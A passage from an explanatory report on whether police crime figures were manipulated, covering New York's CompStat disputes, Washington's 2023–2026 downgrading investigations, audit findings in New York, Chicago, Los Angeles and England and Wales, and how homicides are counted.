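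The share of officers who know of manipulation does not show how many crime reports were altered. In a hypothetical precinct with 200 officers and 1,000 index crimes a year, a commander might have ten robberies rewritten as larcenies. If every officer heard about it, all 200 could truthfully report personal knowledge of manipulation, although it affected 1% of the crimes. If one supervisor instead rewrote 200 reports and told no one, a fifth of the crimes would be recorded wrongly, but a survey would find almost no officers who knew.

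Awareness also builds up over a career, so an officer who learned of three altered reports in fifteen years gives the same answer as one who saw three in a month. To estimate how many crimes were missing, the researchers would have needed a sample of crime reports or victims, which they didn't have. Fuller concluded that a survey alone cannot establish how widespread manipulation was. The 2012 survey is still fairly good evidence that officers from many parts of the department believed it happened.

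According to Allinson, Eterno and Silverman accept that serious crime fell very substantially but dispute by how much. Zimring replied that every police force downgrades some crimes, and that New York did too little of this to discredit the trend.

### Mac Donald's wider case

Mac Donald also had arguments that didn't depend on the surveys' design. She noted that a commissioner who tolerated false figures would send his own officers to the wrong places. A former commander told her that fudging was "a career-ender", worse than reporting an increase. This is a good reason to think the department's leaders wanted accurate data, and it fits the slight rise in pressure for accuracy in CompStat's early years. It is weaker evidence that precinct commanders did, since they had to face the meeting each week and might reasonably hope that an auditor would miss one altered report.

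She argued that hiding crime on a large scale would require a conspiracy running from patrol officers to the commanding officer, and that somebody would expose it. Somebody in the 81st Precinct did, but the order he recorded took a supervisor only a few sentences at a roll call, and supervisors elsewhere could give similar orders without coordinating.

She also argued in City Journal that if police were turning felonies into misdemeanours, misdemeanours should have risen, but they had fallen too. Eterno and Silverman's figures partly counter this. Between 2000 and 2009, felony assaults fell 42% but misdemeanour assaults only 9%, and burglaries fell 41% while criminal trespass rose 71%. Recording a burglary as a trespass is the kind of change one retired officer described in the 2012 survey. Still, serious assaults may really have fallen faster than minor ones. Officers also often discover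 trespass themselves, so more patrols inside buildings could have raised the count. The figures are what one would expect from downgrading, but they don't rule out these other explanations.

Her last argument came after Bratton replaced Raymond Kelly in 2014, returning as commissioner. Eterno and Silverman had criticised Kelly's years in charge most. She wrote in City Journal (2014) that if commanders had faked much of the fall in reported crime under Kelly, a change of leadership should have stopped or reversed that fall. Instead, felonies fell another 4% that year. Silverman declined to answer when she asked him to explain this.

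The argument works well against the charge that commanders under Kelly left out more crimes every year and then stopped when he left, but not against the charge that they left out the same share each year. In that case, the 4% fall would be accurate and the total as incomplete as before.

### Revisions and questions in 2025 and 2026

New York's crime figures are under renewed scrutiny because the department's first announced counts keep turning out too low. In March 2025 it announced 7,821 index crimes for February. *Reality Check*, an analysis for Vital City (Hall, 2026), showed that a year later the department put the total for that same month at 8,250, which is 5.5% higher. The department had also revised subway crimes from 135 to 162, which turned a reported double-digit fall into a slight rise, and murders from 19 to 24.

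Hall says this is not fraud. The department dates each crime by when somebody reported it, so late reports don't change earlier months. The totals change because staff reclassify crimes as they check them. For instance, they may upgrade a misdemeanour assault to a felony after a hospital examination reveals a broken jaw. Hall found that the revisions consistently went in one direction over eight years.

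This makes the first announcements look better than they should, because the department compares the latest month's unrevised figure with a revised figure from the year before. In March 2026 it announced that index crime in February had fallen by about 8% from a year earlier. If the 2026 figure later rises by 5.5%, as the 2025 figure did, the fall will shrink to about 3%. According to Gothamist's *Crime is mostly down in NYC* (2026), the department added more than 900 crimes to its figures for April to June 2025, and a reported fall of 3.4% became one of 0.5%.

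The revisions consistently raise the totals, which shows that first classifications are too lenient more often than too severe. Pressure on precincts could cause that, but so could injuries and losses that turn out to be worse than they first seemed. The department also makes these corrections itself, which would be odd if its leaders were trying to hide the crimes.

On 16 September 2026, the City Council's Public Safety Committee held a hearing on police crime statistics, including how the department collects and audits them. Before the hearing, ABC7 New York's *NYC Council to question NYPD on how crime data is collected* (2026) reported the department's statement that it had several layers of auditing and teams dedicated solely to classifying crimes properly. *NYC Council probes NYPD stats* (Tissera, 2026) reported that members had questions about the data behind the announced declines,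 but those questions are not evidence that anyone falsified a report.

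## What happened to Washington's crime figures between 2023 and 2026?

Washington had 274 homicides in 2023, the most in about 25 years, as WUSA9 (2024) reported. Over the next two years, its police recorded large falls in killings and other violent crime. In August 2025 President Donald Trump claimed that the city had issued fake numbers to look safer than it was, and he took control of its police for a month. The department had already suspended a district commander, Michael Pulliam, over allegations that he had manipulated crime data. A congressional committee, federal prosecutors, the department and the city's inspector general investigated. The department's investigators found that officials had recorded hundreds of crimes as lesser offences, but how much this lowered the city's totals is still unclear.

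### Nine offences in the daily report

The Metropolitan Police Department publishes a daily crime report covering nine kinds of offence, including homicide, sexual abuse, robbery, burglary, theft and assault with a dangerous weapon. According to the D.C. Office of the Inspector General, each incident is counted once, under its most serious offence. The report leaves out lesser offences such as simple assault and unlawful entry, so a more serious crime can be missing from the published figures if police record it as one of them.

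Commanders described two ways this happened. One involved shootings in which nobody was hit. Police could record these as assault with a dangerous weapon, which the daily report includes, or as "endangerment with a firearm", which it omits. The latter is a recently created offence that covers firing a gun recklessly. The choice presumably depends on whether the shooter meant to threaten or hurt someone, which officers may not know when they arrive.

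The other involved burglaries that police recorded as an unlawful entry plus a theft. This lowers the burglary figure, but it may not lower the total, because theft is also one of the nine published offences. To keep the crime out of the total, police would also have to record the theft as something else, such as Washington's offence of "taking property without right". That offence later appeared in the internal investigation far more often than the firearm charge did in the prosecutors' draft.

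### Two reports on the same eight interviews

*Leadership Breakdown* (2025), by the House Oversight Committee's Republican majority staff, came out on 14 December, six days after the police chief, Pamela Smith, announced her resignation. The staff had interviewed eight commanders, seven who ran police districts and one who was suspended. They concluded that Smith had pressed the commanders to produce low public crime figures by any means necessary.

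Commander A (the committee withheld names) gave the clearest example. After a shooting that hit nobody, the commander reported an assault with a dangerous weapon to the patrol chief. The patrol chief consulted a more senior official, then called back to say it sounded like endangerment with a firearm. The commander asked whether this was a question or an instruction. The patrol chief replied that the senior official had said it was endangerment, and the shooting was classified that way.

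Commander A also testified that Smith required these conversations to take place before anyone classified the crime, which no previous chief had required. If so, some downgrading would be very hard to find afterwards, because the first version of the report would already list the lesser offence and an auditor checking for changes would find none.

After taking over a district, Commander B found that calls came in as burglaries but the shift's crime summary listed them as unlawful entry and theft. The commander read the reports, and they described burglaries, such as a resident coming home to an open door and a missing television.

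The commanders also said that Smith reviewed crime with them five times a week, twice in person and three times by video, while earlier chiefs had done so once a week. Commander E recalled having to stand at the front after about 13 robberies in one night and feeling accused of committing them. Several commanders believed they could lose their posts if the figures rose.

Five days later, the House Oversight Committee Democratic staff's *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025) used the same interviews to argue nearly the opposite. Commander D reported no pressure to choose less serious classifications, and Commander F denied even indirect pressure to use the newer charges. Commanders C, G and H thought the daily report was accurate. Commander B, who had found the misrecorded burglaries, said a commander who hid crime would lose officers to other districts.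 Heather Mac Donald had made much the same argument about New York.

The Democrats' best point was Commander D's belief that police would previously have recorded most cases under the new firearm endangerment charge as unlawful discharge, which is less serious. If that's right, the new charge mostly made minor cases look more serious and took few cases away from assault with a dangerous weapon.

Each side left out testimony that weakened its case. The Republicans didn't mention that all eight commanders said crime had fallen since 2023. Even Commander A, one of Smith's harshest critics, said crime was nowhere near its 2023 level. The Democrats omitted the telephone call about the shooting and the misrecorded burglaries. They wrote that commanders consistently denied feeling pressure to downgrade, although Commander A had said there was always pressure to classify crimes as offences outside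 the daily report. The Republican majority had not published the full transcripts when the Democrats replied, so readers couldn't check how either side had chosen its quotations.

The accounts are easier to reconcile than the two reports suggest. Commanders in different districts may have had different experiences, and crime can fall while police understate the crime that remains. But neither staff examined a sample of crime reports, so the interviews can't show how often downgrading happened.

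### What investigators found in the crime reports

The US Attorney's Office for Washington began its own inquiry in August 2025. On 15 December its head, Jeanine Pirro, announced that her staff had reviewed nearly 6,000 crime reports and interviewed more than 50 witnesses. Fox News reported that a significant number of the reports were misclassified in ways that made crime look lower, but Pirro said the conduct did not amount to a crime.

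A leaked draft of her office's findings gave little support to the Republicans' main example. According to the Democratic staff, prosecutors identified only six misclassified endangerment cases, none of which should have been classified as assault with a dangerous weapon. They also found ten aggravated assaults that should have been classified as assault with a dangerous weapon. Nobody can calculate error rates from these counts without knowing how many cases of each kind the prosecutors read. Still, if senior officials had routinely moved shootings into the endangerment category, prosecutors looking for exactly that would probably have found more examples.

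The same draft described a "culture of coercive fear" under Smith, according to Fox 5 DC's *MPD crime data reportedly skewed amid 'culture of coercive fear'*, but its witnesses also reported deliberate downgrading in earlier years. Court records support the witnesses' claims about theft. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, quoted a deposition in which an official confirmed asking a captain in April 2018 to find a solution to the thefts that were driving up his district's statistics. The captain's solution was to record them as "taking property without right". One of the officers who devised the plan acknowledged that they chose this label because the daily report didn't track it. In March 2019 another captain emailed officers to ask them to reclassify minor thefts in the same way.

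The department's internal affairs investigation produced the most specific evidence. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that the 554-page file linked 19 officers to misconduct involving crime data. Investigators counted 157 offences that Pulliam had reclassified. He said he had made the changes for accuracy, and the count alone doesn't show whether he was right. A captain, however, admitted that extreme pressure and mistreatment at crime briefings had led him to label crimes as less severe than they were. Investigators found that he had downgraded 360 thefts to "taking property without right".

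One captain in Washington altered 360 theft reports, which weakens the City of New Orleans's argument that large-scale manipulation would need too many people willing to risk their jobs. Thefts are very common, though, and 360 of them would change a city's total much less than one district's.

The investigators also found that burglaries and assaults with a dangerous weapon were often misclassified in the 7th District, in the south-east of the city. A lieutenant told them everyone knew the district was "cooking the books". That may be true, but like the statements of the retired officers in New York, it doesn't show how many reports were wrong.

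Smith has denied wrongdoing, and said in her farewell speech that she would never compromise her integrity "for a few crime numbers". She did not speak to the internal investigators, and they did not accuse her of ordering anyone to lower the figures. There is good evidence that she put commanders under heavy pressure, because officers of several ranks described it in separate inquiries. The evidence that she personally ordered downgrading is much weaker. In Commander A's account of the shooting, an executive assistant chief made the decision.

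On 5 May 2026 the interim chief, Jeffery Carroll, announced that 13 officers were on administrative leave and faced possible dismissal. He declined to say what investigators had found and noted that some of the 13 had already been on leave over other matters, according to Lybrand's *13 DC police officers placed on leave following probe*. By late July, 11 were still on leave and two had left the department, AP reported. Neither the House nor the federal investigation had found grounds for criminal charges. Disciplinary proceedings were still under way, according to NOTUS's *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting*.

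### Who was checking?

Mayor Muriel Bowser asked the inspector general in December 2025 to look into the allegations. Other investigators were already examining individual cases, so the inspector general's staff studied the department's controls over crime reporting. They interviewed 30 people, rode with patrol officers and reviewed records from 2015 to 2025. Their July 2026 report described a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" in those controls.

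Until about 2013, a Staff Review Unit checked whether the classification on a report matched the officer's narrative. It worked outside the patrol chain of command, could send reports back, and had the final say when officers and sergeants disagreed. The department closed the unit during a change of records system and never replaced it. After that, district commanders and their subordinates were mainly responsible for checking classifications, even though the commanders had to answer for the resulting figures. The department's written orders still assigned duties to the closed unit.

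Mark43, a records system the department adopted later, made the problem worse because authorised users could change approved reports without notifying the officers who wrote them. Staff could legitimately use this power to correct data for federal reporting. The system also logged who edited each report, so the department could have spotted a supervisor who kept turning thefts into lesser offences, but no unit routinely read the logs. The division responsible for identifying risks never assessed crime reporting, even after outside investigations began.

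None of this proves that the published figures were false. The inspector general did not set out to verify individual incidents or assess whether past figures were reliable. Interviewees said supervisors influenced classifications to fit the trends they wanted, but the inspectors did not try to establish how often this happened. They examined 107 reports that supervisors had rejected and found that 66 were returned for missing or inadequate information. Because the sample included only rejected reports, it can't show how many bad reports supervisors approved.

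The department accepted all five of the inspector general's recommendations, at least in part. It agreed to control who can edit reports, update its rules, audit crime reporting regularly, check every year that its policies are current, and create a permanent unit to review reports. It had restricted some editing permissions in April 2026 and expected the new unit to be fully working by the start of 2027.

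The review unit will be independent of the district commanders, which is an improvement, but it will belong to an office under the chief of police, who is also judged by the city's crime figures. If Commander A's account is accurate, the pressure to downgrade crimes came from headquarters, and a unit that reports to headquarters may be reluctant to resist it.

### The dispute over emergency calls

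The department rejected the part of the first recommendation that called for comparing emergency calls with the crime reports that followed. It argued that operators don't classify calls under the city's criminal code and aren't trained to do so, and that an officer who investigates at the scene will naturally reach a different conclusion from an operator after a short phone call. It said that starting from the call would be neither practical nor useful.

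This is a fair objection to treating every mismatch as an error, but the inspector general replied that the comparison was meant to find incidents that police had recorded wrongly or left out. In August 2025, for instance, a police supervisor who thought three calls were about the same event told a dispatcher to put them under one complaint number. The dispatcher questioned this, the calls turned out to be about three separate burglaries, and police then recorded them correctly. Staff said such cases were uncommon, and the supervisor's mistake may have been honest, but if police had filed a single burglary report, a later reader might never have learned of the other two.

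The inspector general's argument is more convincing. Commander B found the misrecorded burglaries by comparing calls with classifications, so the method can be useful. It is also one of the few ways to detect crimes that police never recorded, as the Washington Post showed in Washington in 1972. The department could take a random sample of calls about burglaries or assaults, see which had no matching report, and telephone those callers, rather than investigate every mismatch.

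### Did crime fall as much as police reported?

The inspector general did not test past figures, so the best available check is to compare them with homicides and with what happened after Smith left. The Metropolitan Police Department's *2024 Year-to-Date Crime Comparison* (2024) covers the steepest part of the fall, and its *2026 Year-to-Date Crime Comparison* (2026) covers the first months under her successor. The department labels the figures in both preliminary.

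| Offence | To 26 September, 2023 → 2024 | To 24 March, 2025 → 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Homicide | 210 → 139 (−34%) | 31 → 11 (−65%) |
| Assault with a dangerous weapon | 1,075 → 791 (−26%) | 162 → 225 (+39%) |
| Robbery | 2,555 → 1,567 (−39%) | 338 → 243 (−28%) |

In 2024 recorded assaults fell by less than homicides did. That doesn't rule out downgrading, but the assault figures weren't improving suspiciously fast.

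The longer comparison, from 2023 to 2025, is similar. Marimon's *Reported Violent Gun Crime Trends*, an analysis for a city coordinating agency, uses the department's own counts to show that violent crime fell by 54%, from 5,336 offences to 2,473. The department's homicide count also fell by 54%, from 274 to 126. If falsification alone had produced the fall in violent crime, police would have had to leave out 2,863 offences in 2025, more than they recorded. Nothing in the investigations suggests manipulation on that scale. The largest single count they reported, the captain's 360, consisted of thefts, which aren't violent crimes.

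The assault figures warrant more caution. The R Street Institute's *DC violence has grown far more deadly, despite Dems claiming 30-year low* relayed a finding that the ratio of killings to violent crimes in Washington rose by 38% between 2018 and 2024. Unrecorded assaults would produce such a rise, but so would greater use of guns, and Marimon's figures imply that guns featured in about 39% of recorded violent crimes in 2018 and 60% in 2024. Even the rise in the gun share is ambiguous, because leaving out assaults without guns would also raise it. The ratio of killings to recorded violent crimes was nearly the same in 2023 and 2025, however, at about 51 per 1,000.

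Other sources might help, but they aren't all independent of the police. According to Krugman's *Crime and Self-Promotion*, Jeff Asher, who compiles police data from across the country, thought the city's robbery and assault numbers might be somewhat unreliable. The Democratic staff cited FBI data, emergency room visits for gunshot wounds and gunshot sensors as evidence of the fall, but gave no figures from them. The FBI gets its data mostly from police departments but applies its own definitions, so a crime with a misleading local label may still end up in the right federal category. If an officer leaves a weapon out of the narrative, however, the error will carry into both systems.

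The strongest statistical sign that assaults were missing from Washington's earlier figures appeared in 2026. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Crime in Washington, DC* (2026) found that homicides fell 41% from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while aggravated assaults rose 45%. Mac Donald had taken the continued fall in New York's recorded crime after a change of commissioner as evidence against manipulation, but Washington's recorded assaults jumped within months of Smith's departure.

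Police may have begun recording assaults more fully. By then, two investigations had embarrassed the department, and in February 2026 it had introduced compulsory training in classifying crimes. If the true number of assaults stayed the same and police recorded all of them in 2026, a 45% rise would mean that about 31% were missing from the count a year earlier. That share would be larger if assaults had actually fallen along with killings, and smaller if they had risen.

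But assaults may have risen. Gun assaults increased by only 13%, so much of the growth probably came from attacks without guns, which can increase while killings fall. Extra federal patrols may also have led police to discover more assaults. Robberies kept falling after the new chief arrived, so if police had been downgrading those too, the change of leadership did not bring them back into the count. Hospital records of stabbings and beatings would help to separate these explanations, because they don't depend on how police classify the offence.

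## How many reports were wrong when auditors re-read them?

Auditors in New York and Chicago found errors in roughly 2% to 4% of the reports they re-read. In England and Wales, inspectors estimated in 2014 that police had failed to record 19% of the crimes people reported to them. These figures are hard to compare, because an auditor who re-reads reports can't find a crime that nobody wrote up. Washington's inspector general studied how police check their crime reports but didn't measure how many reports were wrong.

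### What each kind of check can catch

In the simplest audits, reviewers draw a random sample of reports and check whether each officer's narrative fits the category police used. This works only if the narrative includes the details that determine the category, such as the knife in the bus stop robbery.

Some auditors therefore call victims as well. *Managing Crime Counts* (Smith and Purtell 2006), a study of quality control in New York's police department, describes procedures under which auditors called every fifth complainant to confirm the facts. A victim can also say whether an officer lowered the value of stolen property. But many victims don't respond, so police in Philadelphia completed few such calls even though the department encouraged them.

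New York's auditors also looked for crimes with no report. They compared radio calls at random times with what police wrote afterwards, and contacted the people involved. This check still misses a victim who went to a police station without calling first and let an officer talk him out of filing a complaint.

Auditors who sample only theft reports will miss thefts that police filed as something else. The New Orleans Office of Inspector General (2013) found at least 177 incidents in one police district, over seven months, in which a wallet or purse went missing and its owner then discovered unauthorised charges on their cards. Police should have recorded these as thefts but filed them as lost property or miscellaneous incidents, which the published crime figures leave out.

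A low error rate among minor crimes can leave a larger recording gap among serious ones when the minor category is bigger. The recording gap is the share of crimes of a given kind that are missing from the published count. New York police recorded 85,369 petit larcenies and 48,763 grand larcenies in 2004. If 2% of the petit larcenies should have been recorded as grand larcenies, about 1,700 grand larcenies would be missing, equal to 3.5% of the published count.

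### New York's own audits

Between January 1999 and April 2005, auditors in New York's police department reviewed 233,537 crime reports. They moved 4,608 of them (2.0%) to a more serious category and 972 (0.4%) to a less serious one. The error rate rose from 3.4% in 1999 to 4.4% in 2000, then fell to 1.8% by 2004.

Smith and Purtell found these results reassuring. They argued that a department trying to hide crime would not make nearly five times as many corrections upward as downward. That is a fair point about the auditors at headquarters, but each upward correction also means that a precinct had recorded a crime as less serious than the auditors thought it was. About 83% of the errors they corrected were of this kind.

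Some of that imbalance probably came from the auditors' strictness. They followed the letter of the law, so a scratch from a thrown telephone counted as a felony assault even if prosecutors would have treated it as a lesser offense. When they couldn't establish the market value of stolen car headlights, they used the replacement cost. An officer with no stake in the crime total might well have chosen the lesser category in such cases.

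Smith and Purtell also repeated Seidman and Couzens's Washington test by tracking grand larceny as a share of all larcenies. They concluded that the data were inconsistent with downgrading. Washington's share had dropped suddenly after a new police chief arrived, and nothing similar happened in New York in 1994. New York's share did fall slowly, from 39% in 1990 to 33% in 2001, before recovering to 36% in 2004. The $1,000 threshold for grand larceny stayed the same throughout, so rising prices should have pushed the share up. Either more arrests for shoplifting or gradual undervaluing of stolen property could explain the decline.

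The study's main weakness is that it relied on interviews with senior officers and on written procedures, without observing the audits or testing the department's samples. It rated the procedures stronger than those of the eight other large departments it surveyed. They may well have been, but they didn't prevent a 2009 order in Brooklyn's 81st Precinct not to take certain robbery reports. The department was supposed to be checking radio calls against reports by then, yet it took an officer's recording to expose the order.

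### The 2013 committee

In January 2011 Commissioner Raymond Kelly appointed three former federal prosecutors, David Kelley, Sharon McCarthy and Robert Morvillo, to review how the NYPD audited its crime statistics. NBC New York's *NYPD Forms Crime Tracking Panel* reported that the review would probably take about six months. Morvillo died that year, and the other two published their findings in July 2013.

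The committee used the department's own audits to estimate how many serious crimes police had put in the wrong category. Eterno and colleagues point out that it did not re-read complaint reports itself. DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013) reports the committee's estimate that the published figures should have included 619 more felony assaults in 2009 and 782 more in 2010. The committee also calculated how the corrections would change the trend between those years.

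| Offence | Published change, 2009 to 2010 | Corrected change |
|---|---:|---:|
| Robbery | +4.8% | +5.4% |
| Felony assault | +1.1% | +2.0% |
| Burglary | −4.3% | −4.0% |
| Grand larceny | −3.6% | −2.9% |

None of these corrections turns a rise into a fall or the reverse, but all four make 2010 look worse. For felony assault, the recording gap grew from about 3.6% to 4.4%, the direction a commander would want. Growth at that pace for a decade would matter a great deal, but two years of data can't show whether it continued.

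The errors were too small to explain New York's long decline in crime. Published felony assaults fell 62% between 1990 and 2009. If we add the 619 missing assaults to the 2009 figure and assume the 1990 figure had no errors, the fall is still 61%. The estimate covers only misclassified reports, though, not complaints that police never wrote down.

The journalist Jeff Morganteen reported that the committee found more than 2,000 grand larcenies that could have been added to the 2009 count, about 5% of the published figure. The committee based this number on error rates in lesser categories such as petit larceny and lost property, where downgraded crimes are most likely to be. The department's annual crime figures had not taken those error rates into account.

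The committee praised the auditors as professional but found that they made poor use of their results. When a precinct had many errors in its larceny reports, the next audit did not look more closely at larceny there. The department promised to retrain officers who had made the worst errors but had no way to track whether the retraining took place. These errors persisted in some precincts even though supervisors reviewed every report. The committee wrote that this might mean supervisors weren't reviewing reports properly or, at worst, were helping to downgrade crimes.

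Discipline was also rare. *Here's Why the NYPD Changes Your Stolen Property to Lost Property* reported that audits from roughly 2009 to 2011 found at least 800 misclassifications, but that the department pursued only 20 cases, against 53 officers, from 2002 to 2011. Many of the 800 may have been honest mistakes, so the difference doesn't prove that the department let guilty officers go unpunished. One officer said he might instead inflate the crime figures at the end of the year so that his superiors wouldn't expect too much of him later.

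Officers and commanders told the committee that their superiors had not pressed them to manipulate reports. Their accounts contradict the surveys of retired officers, but they are weak evidence. The committee could not compel testimony, and Eterno said it had interviewed people from only four precincts, all chosen by the department. Serving officers in those precincts had little to gain by complaining. The estimates of missing crimes deserve more weight because they came from the department's own auditors and made its figures look worse.

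### Chicago's low error rate and missing victims

The Chicago Office of Inspector General, which is outside the police department, drew a random sample of 383 incidents from the 83,480 assaults, batteries and cases of reckless conduct reported for 2012. Its *Chicago Police Department Assault-Related Crime Statistics Classification and Reporting Audit* (2014) found that 12 of them, or 3.1%, were in the wrong category. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate was probably between 1.6% and 5.4%, well below the 10% acceptable under FBI guidance.

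Most of the mistakes look unintentional. In one case, an officer recorded a simple battery without noticing that the people involved were former roommates, which made it a domestic battery under Illinois law. Nine of the 12 errors did not affect published totals. Of the other three, two left an incident out of the CompStat count and one wrongly added an incident.

Those three cases are too few to measure the recording gap for serious violence. If the audit's rate of two missing incidents in 383 held across the city, about 440 would have been missing, compared with the 7,806 aggravated batteries CompStat counted. But another sample of the same size could easily have contained none or five. The audit is good evidence that officers usually chose a category that matched their own narratives, but it doesn't show whether the narratives were true.

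The same audit found a much larger undercount unrelated to downgrading. Illinois required police to report one offence for each victim of an assault, but Chicago counted one for each incident. A shooting that wounded three people therefore added one to the state figures instead of three. In the sample of serious assaults that the auditors checked, police had miscounted every incident with more than one victim, which left out 24% of the offences.

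This mistake affected the figures that Chicago sent to the state and the FBI, while CompStat followed different rules. Because the mistake was the same each time, it probably distorted the trend much less than the totals. The police later reviewed their serious assault reports for 2012 and 2013 and sent corrected totals to the state, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD Crime Statistics Follow-up Inquiry* (2015).

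### Los Angeles

Los Angeles audited its crime reports less independently. When Smith and Purtell surveyed its police in 2006, the unit that ran CompStat also did the audits. A detective, three officers and three civilians checked each command's figures when that command was due to appear at a CompStat meeting. Outside consultants also did some checking under a court-supervised reform agreement.

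In August 2014 the Los Angeles Times reported that the city's police had recorded nearly 1,200 violent crimes as minor offences in the year to September 2013. Nearly all were aggravated assaults, and including them would have raised the official count of that crime by about 14%. The newspaper extended its analysis in 2015 and estimated that police had misclassified about 14,000 serious assaults between 2005 and 2012. Later that year the police department's inspector general estimated the number at more than 25,000 between 2008 and 2014, an undercount of about 36%.

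The inspector general's estimate comes to about 3,600 assaults a year, three times the newspaper's first count. The newspaper may have found fewer because it worked from officers' summaries, which leave out some details in the full reports. The two may also have treated doubtful cases differently, such as a threat with a weapon that injured nobody. Either way, the undercount was far too large, and too consistently in one direction, to be random error. Officers could still have made these errors because they shared a misunderstanding of the rules.

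Los Angeles probably had a worse problem than Chicago, but the roughly tenfold gap between their figures doesn't show how much worse, because the two percentages measure different things. Chicago's 3.1% is a share of all assault-related reports, most of them minor, while the Los Angeles figure compares missing serious assaults with the number of serious assaults police counted.

### England and Wales

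Police in England and Wales follow national counting rules, which define the offences they must report to the government. By early 2014, some forces were already auditing themselves against those rules. The Northumbria Police and Crime Commissioner's *Audit of Crime Recording Standards* (2014) describes this auditing at one force. But a serving London officer had told Parliament that police were manipulating their figures. In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority, which regulates official statistics, removed the "National Statistics" status, the official mark of quality, from police recorded crime.

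The police inspectorate then examined all 43 forces. Its inspectors started from calls and other reports by the public and checked whether police had recorded the crimes described in them. In November 2014 they estimated that police had not recorded 19% of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. The share was higher for violence (33%) and sexual offences (26%). An audit like Chicago's would have found few of these unrecorded crimes.

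The inspectorate repeatedly inspected forces and published a recording rate for each. Nationally, the estimated share of reported crimes that police recorded rose from 80.5% in 2014 to 92.4% in later inspections. Recorded violence rose steeply over the same period, but the national victim survey, which asks households what crimes they suffered, showed no matching rise. Government statisticians attributed much of the increase in recorded violence to better recording, which a politician judged only on the recorded figures would have had reason to oppose.

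The statistics regulator acknowledged the progress in a 2024 review, but the general police figures still lacked the quality mark they had lost ten years earlier.

### Did homicide get a different status?

In England and Wales, the regulator later assessed the homicide figures separately and restored their mark of quality. The figures come from the Homicide Index, a national record of each case that the government updates as investigations and trials bring new information. Police still supply the information, but officials can check a few hundred deaths a year one by one, which they could never do with millions of thefts and assaults.

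Chicago's inspector general also treated homicide differently, leaving it out of the audit. Murders had risen in 2012 and drawn national attention, so the staff considered whether police might be recording some as involuntary manslaughter or reckless homicide. They found that only 19 of the 6,260 homicides reported since 2001 were in those categories and judged the risk to be low. Police can't have hidden many murders in those two categories, but the check would have missed any killing they recorded as an accident or an unexplained death, since it would not have been among the 6,260.

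### Does repeated auditing narrow the gap?

The improvement in England and Wales is the best evidence that outside inspections make police recording more accurate. The inspectors came from outside the forces, looked for missing reports as well as wrong categories, and published results that police leaders had to answer for. New training and greater public attention to sexual offences may also have helped, but recording is unlikely to have improved so much without the inspections.

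New York's experience is more mixed. *NYPD Crime Statistics Off by up to 229 Incidents a Month* (Weiss and Chiwaya, 2015) reported that the department's auditors caught a serious case in the 40th Precinct in the Bronx, where officers had failed to process 55 complaints properly over four months in 2014. This made an 11% fall in crime look like 14%. The department removed the commander and brought charges against 19 officers. That is a better result than in the 81st Precinct, where the department investigated only after an officer came forward.

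Still, more than 25 years of auditing haven't made the first announced figures accurate. Hall examined 95 monthly totals from 2018 to 2025, and Gothamist reported that the department later revised every one of them upward, by 2.7% on average. The revisions to subway crime grew from about 2% a year before 2023 to 11% in 2025. Larger revisions could mean that precincts have become more lenient or that auditors have become more thorough, and we can't tell which from the revised totals alone. Either way, auditing has made the final figures more accurate than the announced ones.

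Eterno, who praised the current commissioner's oversight, told Gothamist that the department should also have an outside auditor, as public companies do. This seems right, because a department that audits itself has an interest in reporting a low error rate, just as a precinct does in reporting low crime. Washington's police were also able to close their review unit for years without replacing it. An outside auditor would help most by starting from emergency calls and victims, where the English and Welsh inspectors found the largest gap.

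The table gives the main results. The percentages have different denominators, so a higher one doesn't always mean worse policing.

| Place | Year | Audit method | Error rate | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 1999–2005 | Police auditors reviewed crime reports | 2.4% of reports | 83% of errors made crimes look less serious |
| New York | 2009 | Committee extrapolated from police audits | 3.6% of felony assaults missing | Count too low |
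| New York | 2010 | Committee extrapolated from police audits | 4.4% of felony assaults missing | Count too low |
| Chicago | 2012 | Inspector general compared narratives with categories | 3.1% of assault-related reports | Mixed, with little effect on totals |
| Chicago | 2012 | Inspector general counted victims in serious assaults | 24% of offences missing | Count too low |
| Los Angeles | 2008–2014 | Inspector general reviewed assault classifications | Aggravated assaults undercounted by about 36% | Count too low |
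| England and Wales | 2014 | Inspectors compared calls and other reports with crime records | 19% of reported crimes missing | Count too low |
| England and Wales | Later inspections | Inspectors compared calls and other reports with crime records | About 8% of reported crimes missing | Count too low |

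## How are homicides counted, and can one be kept out?

Chicago's inspector general checked only deaths that police had already recorded as homicides. To find a killing that police recorded as something else, an auditor needs a second list from outside the department. A complete outside list rarely exists for assaults or thefts, but medical examiners and health departments keep a record of every known death.

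### From the body to the two totals

Suppose the man at the bus stop had held on to his laptop and the robber had stabbed him to death. State laws require a medical examiner or a coroner, who has similar duties, to investigate every homicide and other sudden, unexpected death, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *The Nation's Two Measures of Homicide*. In New York, hospitals and police officers are supposed to call the medical examiner's office about any suspicious death.

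According to City Limits (2010), a New York magazine, an investigator from the office next telephones the officer at the scene, and an examiner then goes to look at the body. If anything seems to need more work, the office takes over the case. In the first five months of 2010, it heard of about 20,000 deaths, took over 5,500 of them and performed 4,000 autopsies.

The examiner has to decide both the cause and the manner of death. The cause is the injury or disease that killed the man, in this case a stab wound. The manner is natural, accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined. For a medical examiner, homicide means any death caused by another person's act, whether or not the act was a crime.

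Both findings go on the death certificate. A funeral director adds the victim's age, race and other personal details, and the certificate goes to the state's vital statistics office, or to the city's own office in New York and Washington. The National Center for Health Statistics then codes certificates from the whole country under an international classification and counts the homicides.

When detectives open a murder case, the police department adds one to its homicide count. Under the system the FBI used until 2021, most departments sent the FBI monthly totals, usually through a state agency, and a separate form describing each killing. Participation was voluntary, and between 85% and 90% of the homicides in the totals also had a form. The form recorded what police believed after their initial investigation, so a later acquittal didn't remove the killing from the count.

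### How independent is the medical record?

The two records partly rely on the same information. The Bureau of Justice Statistics points out that medical examiners often work closely with police on homicides, which is one reason the records usually agree. Examiners often can't determine the manner of death from the body alone. Michael Baden, a former chief medical examiner of New York, told City Limits that a person who falls from a height has the same injuries whether he slipped, jumped or was pushed. Unwitnessed drownings and deaths in fires raise the same problem. The examiner needs to know what witnesses saw, and much of that comes from detectives. If they missed the evidence of a push, both records might list the death as an accident.

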